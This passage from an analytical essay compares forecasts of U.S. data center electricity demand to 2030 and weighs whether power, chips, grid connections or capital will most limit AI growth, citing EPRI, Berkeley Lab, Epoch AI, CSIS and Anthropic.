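That range is wide because the scenarios assume different shares of projects get built, as EPRI (2026) explains in an FAQ. The low scenario includes most sites now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all sites under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The high scenario assumes that all sites under construction or in advanced planning, and 30% of those in early planning, open by 2030. Data centers would use 9%, 13% or 17% of U.S. electricity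 in 2030 under the low, medium and high scenarios, respectively.

EPRI's high scenario also shows that comparing gigawatts can be misleading. Its 132 GW of capacity uses 790 TWh, while the 148 GW in Berkeley Lab's reference case uses only 649 TWh, because EPRI counts the capacity of the computing equipment and Berkeley Lab counts the capacity of the grid connection. In slides on its scenarios, EPRI gives loads of 45 to 94 GW for 2030. These match the average loads implied by its terawatt-hours and are 70 to 80% of the computing equipment's capacity.

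In September 2025, S&P Global's research group forecast that data centers and crypto mines would need 108 GW of grid power in 2028 and 134 GW in 2030. A BloombergNEF analyst has since told Utility Dive that S&P expects more than 180 GW in 2030. Steady growth from 2025 to that level would put demand at about 120 GW in 2028.

| Forecast | What it counts | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | IT capacity | about 75 GW* | 121 GW |
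| BloombergNEF, projects | Installed capacity | about 82 GW* | 118 GW |
| BloombergNEF, chip sales | Installed capacity | none given | about 160 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues | IT capacity, with crypto mines | none given | 56–132 GW |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | Interconnection capacity | 74–132 GW | none given |
| Smith and colleagues | Interconnection capacity | 106 GW | 148 GW |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Grid power, with crypto mines | 108 GW | 134 GW |
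| S&P's later forecast | Data center demand | about 120 GW* | above 180 GW |

*Calculated from the forecaster's figures for other years, assuming steady growth.

Much of the disagreement about 2028 disappears once the units match. McKinsey expects data centers to add 84 GW of IT load by 2030, for which it counts 120 GW of total power demand. At that ratio, its 75 GW of IT capacity in 2028 would need about 107 GW of power, almost the same as Berkeley Lab's 106 GW. The agreement is closer than the evidence warrants, since both numbers depend on rough conversions, but the two forecasts plainly describe a buildout of similar size. (Anthropic's much-cited estimate of 50 GW by 2028 is for AI alone.)

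The project and equipment methods also support each other. EPRI counted construction sites and Berkeley Lab counted servers, yet EPRI's new range is roughly consistent through 2028 with Berkeley Lab's range from 2024. An error in IDC's shipment data would not affect EPRI's list of sites.

### Requests for power that nobody will use

Many local forecasts start with requests for grid connections, and developers ask for far more power than they will use. A company that wants one data center can apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. Utility Dive quotes an American Public Power Association official as saying developers commonly "shop around" the same project. Other applicants have no tenant and hope to sell a site once it has a connection. McKinsey counts requests from large customers totaling nine times the growth in data center demand it expects by 2030. The contracted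 and high-confidence projects alone total about twice that growth.

Ohio provides the clearest test of how serious such requests are. After the utility American Electric Power introduced special terms for large customers there, their requested capacity fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. Some of the missing 24 GW may have been real projects that moved to places with easier terms, but for such moves to explain most of the drop, developers would have had to give up many sites rather than accept the new terms.

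Utilities discount the requests for this reason, though perhaps not enough. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) notes that traditional regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a customer who promises growth. Many of the requests behind utility forecasts came from developers who had not yet signed a contract.

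Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) compiles the forecasts that utilities file with federal regulators. Expected five-year growth in the national summer peak rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 166 GW in the 2025 filings, and data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166. Slides published by NASEO, the association of state energy officials, compare that 90 GW with two other estimates of about 60 and 65 GW, one of them based on chip shipments. Grid Strategies itself concluded that utilities had overstated data center growth by roughly 25 GW, according to Utility Dive. A co-author of the report also criticized some utilities for assuming that new data centers would run close to full load nearly all the time.

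A better forecast would discount each request separately. The *2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025) describes an industry task force's proposal that forecasters state five things about every large project: how likely it is to be built, when it will get power, how much of the requested power it will use, how fast it will grow, and how its load will vary. If a developer requests 1,000 MW, has a 50% chance of building, and would peak at 45% of the approved connection, as the older Texas sites did, the expected addition to the grid's peak is 225 MW.

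Bloom Energy argues that developers' expectations are not just optimism, because grid operators have also raised their forecasts. The Texas operator, for example, raised its forecast of data center growth by 2030 from 29 GW to 77 GW. This argument is partly circular, since grid operators base their forecasts partly on developers' requests. However, PJM, which runs the largest U.S. grid, lowered its forecast of peak demand for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

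### Checking the forecasts against chip supply

In a July 2025 study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, London Economics International tested the utilities' forecasts by asking whether the world could make enough chips to fill the data centers. It added up data center forecasts for regions with 77% of U.S. electricity demand, using the low case wherever there was a choice. The forecast total rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, with 57 GW of growth from 2025 through 2030.

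London Economics International estimated that each new AI chip, including its share of cooling, storage and networking, would require a little over 1,500 watts if sold in 2025 and more than 1,750 watts by 2030. If world production of AI chips grew by 10.7% a year, all the chips made from 2025 through 2030 could use 63 GW. To meet the forecasts, U.S. data centers would need more than 90% of those chips, but the country buys slightly less than half of the world's chips today. The firm concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

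The logic is sound, but the result depends on the 10.7%. The firm regarded it as generous, because the chip industry's growth over the past decade was 6.1% a year. IDC's later forecast has accelerator shipments to the United States growing by about 18% a year through 2030, and each chip will also draw more power. From those shipments, Smith and colleagues get an increase of about 52 GW in average load between 2024 and 2030, with the increase in peak load higher still. That is close to the growth that London Economics International had ruled out. (IDC's probable overcount of U.S. custom chips would inflate the figure somewhat.)

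The starting point of under 9 GW is also odd, because Berkeley Lab estimates an average load of 22 GW for 2024. The regional forecasts must leave out many existing data centers, even allowing for the missing 23% of the country. The study gives good reasons to distrust connection requests, but its claim that chip supply rules out 57 GW of growth has not held up.

### Forecasts that were too low

In a 2016 report, Berkeley Lab forecast that data center electricity use would stay roughly flat. Use began to climb the next year and had nearly tripled by 2023. The model counted equipment in detail, but the GPU servers that drove much of the growth were barely on the market in 2016.

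Forecasters have also underestimated the recent boom. EPRI's projections for 2030 are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because developers announced or started so many projects in the following 18 months. In early 2025 the IEA forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Berkeley Lab uses a similar method, but its reference case is now about 50% higher, at 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about server and accelerator shipments.

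BloombergNEF has admitted that it "underestimated installed data-center capacity in 2025." The actual total was 16% above its forecast, and nearly every region had more than it expected. The error was largest in Texas, where it had estimated 7.4 GW and found 8.9 GW. Duplicate requests cannot explain this underestimate, because the additional capacity is already installed.

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 has changed much more. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that it rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026. The largest reason for the latest increase was 101 GW of newly announced projects, and forecasters have the most reason to doubt announcements. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest U.S. projects, totaling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data center. The typical large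 project is now 8.7 times the size of the largest one its developer has completed.

New announcements can change the 2028 total much less. BloombergNEF puts the time from the start of planning to opening at 5.3 years for the four largest cloud companies and 8.4 years for other developers. Those times are getting shorter, but nearly every large campus that will be running in 2028 must already be under construction or well into planning. The main uncertainty for that year is how many known projects will open on time.

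## The case that electricity is the tightest limit on AI

People who think electricity is the tightest limit on AI expect many of those projects to open late because they cannot get power in time. They argue that AI becomes more capable as companies use more compute, that compute requires chips and chips require power, and that the power system takes the longest of these to expand. They conclude that extra power would speed up AI more than extra chips would.

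The two middle links are physical necessities because computation requires chips and chips require electricity. The first link is a pattern researchers have observed, called a scaling law, in which a model's performance improves predictably as its training compute grows. A scaling law describes the gain from more compute when the methods stay the same, so it leaves open whether better methods would bring a larger gain.

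The last step in the argument is about timing. Long waits for grid connections hold AI back when demand grows faster than planners expected, as it did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If companies could foresee their demand, they could apply early enough to avoid a delay, even if a connection took seven years and a chip order took one.

### CSIS on power and "Watt's Law"

In its 2025 paper on the electricity bottleneck, CSIS supports the timing claim with developers' behavior. Developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", how long a site must wait for electricity, and care much less about the price of that electricity. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data center because the grid would have taken too long, even though their unit cost was far higher than a large gas plant's. This is good evidence that companies will pay heavily for early power,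 but xAI did get the power. CSIS also asserts, without giving a number, that the largest cloud companies could not power the chips they already had.

U.S. power plants had a total capacity of 1,318 GW, up 172 GW since 2010, but grid operators have to plan for the hours of highest demand, when a solar farm may produce little. PJM rates each type of plant by the share of its capacity that operators can count on in those hours: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those ratings, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

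CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data center demand needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. CSIS concedes that its adjustment is rough, and the conclusion applies only to peak hours, so it is weaker if data centers can use less power then. CSIS is less careful with its demand figures. It expects about 80 GW of data centers to use more than 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running at full load all year would use only 701 TWh. Even if the 80 GW excludes cooling, the sites would have to average over 80% of full load to use that much.

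OpenAI funded the paper, and would benefit directly from the faster permits and connections it recommends.

The later CSIS paper on "Watt's Law," which had no direct sponsor, starts from the history of chips. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage at the same time, so chips did more work without running much hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leaked too much current at lower voltages. The paper predicts that companies and countries will compete on tokens per joule, the amount of text or other output an AI system produces per unit of energy.

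That is a sensible measure of efficiency, but it cannot show that power is scarce, because operators want more output per joule whether or not it is. The paper's most direct evidence of scarcity comes from ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML warned that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability", but it was describing what might happen if the industry did not deal with cost and power. It also sells equipment for making more efficient chips. CSIS accepts that markets can fix power shortages eventually, but worries that foreign rivals will build faster in the meantime.

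### Anthropic's 50 GW

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the U.S. AI industry will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. One of the two methods that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to reach this estimate was to collect other organizations' forecasts for 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW of AI computing equipment in the United States, and Berkeley Lab forecast 74 to 132 GW for U.S. data centers of every kind. The think tank RAND forecast 117 GW for AI worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and half of RAND's figure would be nearly 60 GW.

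Anthropic also made an estimate from its own plans, in which it expected to train a single model in a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If four or five companies did the same, training the leading models would take 20 to 25 GW in 2028. Anthropic cites a common expectation that inference will need at least that much more.

The 50 GW figure is Anthropic's estimate of what the country needs to stay ahead, not a forecast of what companies will build. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, estimates U.S. AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025 and projects that it will pass 50 GW by 2030, two years after Anthropic says the country will need it.

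CSIS wrote in 2025 that power was already the binding constraint, while Anthropic expected infrastructure to start significantly limiting U.S. AI by 2028. A gigawatt-scale site takes up to two years to build, so one that opens in 2028 would need its permits by 2026, and many approvals take years. Anthropic buys computing on a vast scale and wants the government to speed up those approvals, so it has an interest in a high estimate of power demand.

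### The forecast for the largest training runs

Anthropic's 5 GW for one training run in 2028 is far above the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast a month later. Their method starts with the growth of training compute and divides it by two trends that hold power down:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

A training run that lasts twice as long can do the same work with half the machines, so it draws less power. If each year compute grows fourfold, chips become 40% more efficient and runs become 26% longer, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold. The power of the leading training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. The table shows EPRI and Epoch AI's assumptions for the years to 2030 and the power growth they imply under this formula.

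| Factor, growth per year | Past | Slower power growth | Faster power growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 52% | 33% |
| Run length | 26–50% | 20% | 10% |
| Power | 2.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.9-fold |

The past range for efficiency gains comes from two datasets, one covering a broad set of GPUs that improved by 26% a year and the other covering nine widely used AI chips that improved by 40%. The lower assumption is the average, 33%. The higher assumption adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but would let chips calculate about twice as fast for the same power. Spreading that doubling over five years raises the annual gain from 33% to 52%.

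Training runs cannot keep getting longer at their old pace. Many leading models train for around 100 days, and an earlier analysis found that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, using better chips and algorithms, would finish at the same time with a better model. Competition pushes companies toward even shorter runs. If run length grows more slowly, companies need more machines at once, which is the main reason the forecast is steeper than the past trend.

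EPRI and Epoch AI drew random combinations of the three growth rates, with compute growing 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year. In most of the results, power grew 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6-fold. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. These figures are peak power for the whole facility, including cooling.

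One weakness is that EPRI and Epoch AI did not model limits on the power supply. The forecast estimates how much power companies would want if compute kept growing, and Epoch AI cautions that the upper end may not be feasible. The three trends also affect one another. Companies that cannot lengthen their training runs may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters, and more efficient chips may lead them to do more computing rather than use less power. Companies could also run out of money before they run out of power, since at this pace a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

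### Checking the forecast in late 2026

The forecast implies that the largest runs need roughly 400 to 650 MW by November 2026. Nobody publishes the power use of individual runs, but at least three sites are big enough. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Musk's SpaceX, has 946 MW of IT capacity, which ranks it between New Carlisle and Abilene in capacity. Including cooling and losses, each of the three sites totals 1.1 to 1.4 GW. Any of them could support a run about twice the forecast size if one company used the whole site, though three companies share Colossus 2.

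According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If hardware efficiency improved by 33 to 52% a year, the power needed by the record site grew about 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year.

The largest sites have therefore kept up with a forecast that assumes no shortage of power. This counts against the strong claim, at least for the leading companies' training so far. Smaller companies may still have lacked the power they needed, and the leaders did not just wait for the grid. For example, xAI powered its Colossus 2 site quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

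Anthropic's projection of 5 GW for a single training run looks less accurate. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW of IT capacity, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That is more than EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for a single run, but about half of what Anthropic projected. A 5 GW run would have to link several sites, which may be feasible, since Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. The lack of a 5 GW site could mean that a shortage of power held back construction, as Anthropic warned, or that the company's projection was too high.

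### What company leaders have said

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has given the most direct testimony. Tom's Hardware reports that when he was asked about a possible glut of compute, he said the bigger problem was power and that he might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He also said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power ready for the chips. Shortages of electricians or cooling equipment can delay these buildings, as can a shortage of electricity. His remarks show that chips were not Microsoft's limit at the time, but they don't separate a lack of electricity from the other causes of delay.

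Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that power was the limiting factor for AI deployment. He predicted that, perhaps within the year, the industry would be "producing more chips than we can turn on" (Fortune, 2026). Tesla, which he runs, sells batteries and solar equipment.

In November, Musk said that Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of the year. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya responded that power is "THE binding constraint", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026). At 1,000 watts each, the rating of one Blackwell model, the chips alone would draw 1.2 GW, and the servers containing them would draw about 1.8 GW at Epoch AI's ratio for a recent Nvidia design. Epoch AI projects only 1.531 GW of IT capacity there in early 2027. That shortfall of about 0.3 GW gives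 Palihapitiya's claim some support, although Epoch AI's capacity estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that his company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. Nvidia's customers have less reason to buy chips they cannot plug in. Huang has also estimated that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data center costs about $10 billion in revenue, according to Liu (2026) in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an overview for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The estimate explains why companies pay so much for speed, but it applies to any cause of delay, including a late shipment of chips.

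Liu concludes that power has replaced chips as the bottleneck. Liu also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that U.S. data centers will need 97 GW by 2028 and fall 70 GW short. The shortfall drops to 33 GW after counting gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects for data centers. The 97 GW probably covers only new demand, because a 70 GW shortfall would otherwise leave data centers with 27 GW, less than the 34 GW that Berkeley Lab's estimates imply they already draw on average in 2026. Liu adds that Anthropic's share prospectus lists access to power as a business risk.

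Other executives describe a capacity shortage without blaming power alone. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects demand to exceed the company's cloud capacity through 2027. Higher prices for memory and other components have added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026.

### The comparison with China

According to Anthropic, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added several dozen. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, puts China's reserve margin (spare capacity above peak demand) at 80 to 100% or more, compared with about 15% in U.S. regions. He said in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that China treats data centers as a way to use excess supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) calls the difference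 an "electron gap" that favors China.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, and at PJM's ratings 400 GW of solar would count as only 52 GW at peak. If the reported reserve margin counts solar and wind at full capacity, the true margin is also smaller.

Despite its abundant power, China does not have more AI compute than the United States, because it is short of advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

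Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100 equivalents of compute on 170 MW of power, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 per megawatt. To match Colossus 2's total compute with Horinger's mix of chips, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW and nearly 14 times as many chips as Horinger has, and the power would be easier for China to supply than the chips.

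CSIS anticipates this reply. China could make up for weaker chips by running very large numbers of them, so that U.S. export controls on chips raise its costs without stopping it. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for this, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the export controls, expects China's shortage to get worse.

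Chinese companies' plans are consistent with this. The AI developer DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that could eventually reach gigawatt scale, but its schedule for installing at least 160,000 Huawei chips depends on how fast Huawei can make them, according to TechNode (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that some older Chinese computing capacity is underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination.

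China's experience shows that a large power surplus is not enough to lead in compute. Power could still be the tightest limit in the United States, where companies can buy the best chips. Goujon and colleagues also rate Chinese and G7 models as roughly equal despite the gap in chips, which suggests that capability depends less on compute than the first link of the chain implies.

### From precondition to constraint

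Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School calls energy "necessary but not sufficient" in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*. He sees a shortage of dependable power at the right place and time, not of electricity overall. Almost everyone in the debate could accept that view, but it is much weaker than the claim that power limits AI more than anything else.

For electricity to be the tightest limit on AI, chips would have to be sitting unused for lack of power across much of the industry, not just at one company for a few months. An extra gigawatt would then quickly add compute. If the chips are unused because of a shortage of buildings or memory, more power would change little.

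For electricity to be the tightest limit, companies must also have no way to avoid the wait by paying more, generating their own electricity or building elsewhere. If they can avoid it, the shortage makes AI more expensive without necessarily slowing it. Building abroad would let AI advance at full speed while the United States lost the data centers. CSIS's claim about U.S. dominance could then be true even if power did not limit AI progress worldwide.

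Finally, the added compute would have to improve AI more than a comparable gain in algorithms would, which grid measurements cannot establish.

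## The case that power can be bought and other inputs run short first

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. A company that owns tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford several times the normal price of electricity if that gets the chips running sooner. High prices in turn give other companies a reason to build power plants and the equipment for them. If this argument is right, advanced chips or money will run short before power does.

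### What a year of electricity costs

A steady 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh of electricity a year, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh, a millionth of a TWh) and about $1.05 billion at $120.

The equipment costs far more. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips could cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes $32.4 billion for about 3,557 server racks at $9.1 million each and $14.6 billion for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site is similar, at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power. If the racks last five years and the rest lasts 15, Foxconn's figures come to about $7.4 billion a year before interest.

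| Price per MWh | Electricity per year | Electricity, chips and buildings per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $8.0 billion | 7% |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | $8.5 billion | 12% |
| $240 | $2.10 billion | $9.6 billion | 22% |

Doubling the electricity price from $60 raises the yearly cost of the site by about 7%, and quadrupling it adds 20%. Delay is much more expensive. Racks that lose a fifth of their original value each year lose about $540 million in a month, so leaving them idle for one month costs about as much as the extra $526 million a year from doubling the electricity price. If Huang is right that a quarter's delay to a site of this size costs $10 billion in revenue, that $526 million equals about five days of revenue.

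In Epoch AI's more detailed model, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, including staff, taxes and the cost of capital. The model assumes electricity costs $83.40 per MWh, the equipment averages 71% of its capacity, and cooling and losses add 14%. Those inputs imply about $590 million a year for electricity, again 7% of the total. If the computing hardware lasted only three years, the total would be about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall below 5%. With a seven-year life, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 8%.

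Foxconn's own figure for electricity is higher, about $1.3 billion a year. For a steady 1 GW, that works out to nearly $150 per MWh, and electricity would still be only 15% of the yearly cost.

Electricity's share of the cost has probably fallen as chips have become more expensive. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives an older estimate of $10 billion for a 1 GW facility and about $20 billion for its chips. Assuming the same facility and chip lifetimes and electricity at $60 per MWh, the share would have been 10%.

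All these shares are for new chips. The owner of five-year-old servers has already paid for them and only has to decide whether their revenue covers the cost of running them, much of which is electricity. If power became expensive, owners would retire the oldest machines first, and newer ones could use their grid connections.

However, power's small share of AI costs shows only that AI companies can outbid other customers. If supply cannot grow for several years, higher bids will change who gets the power without increasing the supply.

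### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain made this case in the December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists its subtitle as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

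Epoch AI's later guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), reaches much the same conclusion. Ostrovsky expects U.S. AI data centers to demand about 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of U.S. industry drew in 2025. He thinks the country will "probably" meet that demand, because companies that are willing to pay for chips can probably pay for power too.

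U.S. electricity generation has not grown in decades, but this is weak evidence that supply can't expand, because demand has not grown either. The average price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, has been roughly flat since the early 2000s, which would be hard to explain if suppliers had been unable to expand. Utilities have responded to the recent growth in demand with plans to invest $1.1 trillion over five years, twice their rate of the past decade, according to a trade group cited by The Information. But regulated utilities profit from building, so their plans may exceed real demand.

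Ostrovsky cites xAI as an example of speed because it used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. But reaching 100 GW would take about 700 data centers of that size.

Ostrovsky acknowledges the difficulties. Solar power is intermittent, and batteries run down after a few hours. Data centers could free up 76 GW of grid capacity by cutting their annual use by just 0.25%, at the times of highest demand, but Ostrovsky concedes that they would already be doing this if it were easy. Utilities might also fail to keep up, which would cause shortages.

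Ostrovsky is less worried that a single training run could need more power than the largest U.S. plant can generate, about 7 GW, because companies could link several data centers.

The forecast is also sensitive to dates. Epoch AI and EPRI had projected that U.S. AI capacity would pass 50 GW by 2030, half of Ostrovsky's figure. Ostrovsky says data centers' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, the gap between 50 and 100 GW is about one year's growth, so the country could have enough power in 2030 but run short a year later.

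Epoch AI's researchers have been more concerned about power in the past. An earlier paper of theirs, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, found that the power needs of AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. In a study of a hypothetical national AI project, however, Epoch AI judged that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips "for a while". That judgment doesn't carry over directly to private companies, because a government can override local objections and reassign existing power plants.

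### A shortage of plants or a shortage of connections

A data center can lack electricity because the region's power plants cannot meet peak demand, which is a shortage of generation. It can also lack electricity because of a shortage of delivery, when the plants can produce enough but the data center has no line, transformer or approved connection to receive it.

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, Gillett (2026) agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck on AI's growth but argues that the problem in the United States is delivering power, not a shortage of energy. Before a new data center or power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrades. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Operators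 take applicants in order of arrival, so some of the most valuable projects are stuck behind less important ones.

Gillett's figures are for power plants, which somewhat blurs the distinction between generation and delivery. If a finished plant waits years to connect, its would-be customers are short of generation because of a delivery problem.

National growth rates fit Gillett's view better than press coverage often suggests. Drawing on work by the insurance broker Howden, Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that data center power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centers use only about 6% of U.S. electricity, so 19% growth in their demand adds about 1.1% to the national total. A grid that grew by 2% could cover that and leave some room for other customers. Even the faster growth that Berkeley Lab gives for 2026, about 68 TWh, is only 1.6% of national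 demand.

The same calculation gives a much worse result in Virginia. Data centers bought 28% of the electricity that Dominion's subsidiary sold there in 2025, so 19% growth in their purchases would add more than 5% to its sales there in a single year.

Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, according to Ostrovsky. The increase could be an early sign of a regional shortage of generation, but some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

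Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global find pockets of spare generating capacity around the country, but expect data centers to outgrow the plants and transmission lines. If they are right, Gillett's diagnosis is more accurate now than it will be at the end of the decade. They still do not expect demand to go unmet, and predict that buyers will pay a premium for power in the most constrained places and hours, and for sources that don't depend on the grid.

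High prices do more to relieve a shortage of generation than a shortage of delivery. They reward anyone who builds a power plant, but they cannot move a data center up a first-come, first-served connection queue. A developer who faces a shortage of delivery has to build where the grid has room or generate power on site.

### Chips or money as the tighter limit

If companies can overcome a power shortage by spending more, another input must limit how fast AI grows, most likely advanced chips. According to a summary of his views in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that U.S. power supply will grow by about 20 GW a year without much trouble. He expects AI to run short of processors instead, and especially of the memory they use. Berkeley Lab's reference case requires about 19 GW of additional interconnection capacity a year from 2025 to 2030. Patel's 20 GW would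 barely cover that, even if data centers got all of it.

If Patel is right, powered buildings should stand empty while their owners wait for chips, and the price of chips or memory should rise faster than the price of sites with power. If many companies had chips in storage, like those Nadella described at Microsoft, that would be evidence against his view.

Others think money will run out first. The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck in the AI buildout. Huang has put the cost of 1 GW at up to $50 billion, and the total could approach $7 trillion by 2030 under a McKinsey forecast of demand. The Information's article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out AI computing and have to borrow heavily to build it. They may well be short of money when Google is not. But even the largest companies are reaching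 the limit of what they can fund from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, doubts that money is the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly that much. Most of this debt depends on two larger companies, Broadcom and Google, which agreed to cover part of the losses if the tenants stop paying. This is only one well-connected borrower, and a developer without such a backer might have failed to borrow the money. Finance would be the tightest limit only if developers with powered sites and firm chip orders were cancelling projects because nobody would lend to them.

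A shortage of money would also weaken the argument that power can be bought. AI companies can outbid everyone else for electricity only while investors keep paying for the chips.

### What money cannot buy

Grid connections are the clearest exception to the rule that paying more gets supply faster, because price has no effect on who connects first or how soon. According to SemiAnalysis, developers now post large deposits and letters of credit, or promise to pay for new generation whether or not they use it. In many cases the utility faces no penalty for delivering late, even when the customer has committed billions of dollars. This is an objection to the logic of the economic argument, but it applies only to grid power. SemiAnalysis concludes that generating power on site is often the most attractive choice for new gigawatt-scale data centers, and a company can pay for that.

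On-site power has its own queue, since many companies want the same turbines. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site generation in part of 2026 alone, and that Google plans 930 MW of gas turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Any one buyer can get turbines sooner by paying more, but the industry as a whole can't until manufacturers expand. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, so the only question is how quickly they will. It may not be soon enough for a company that needs power in 2028.

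Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* argues more broadly that technology companies plan around product cycles, while power systems expand only as fast as construction and regulation allow. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what would most speed up the supply of compute, he answered "Electrons." This is consistent with the claim that high prices eventually bring more supply, but that supply could be several generations of AI models away.

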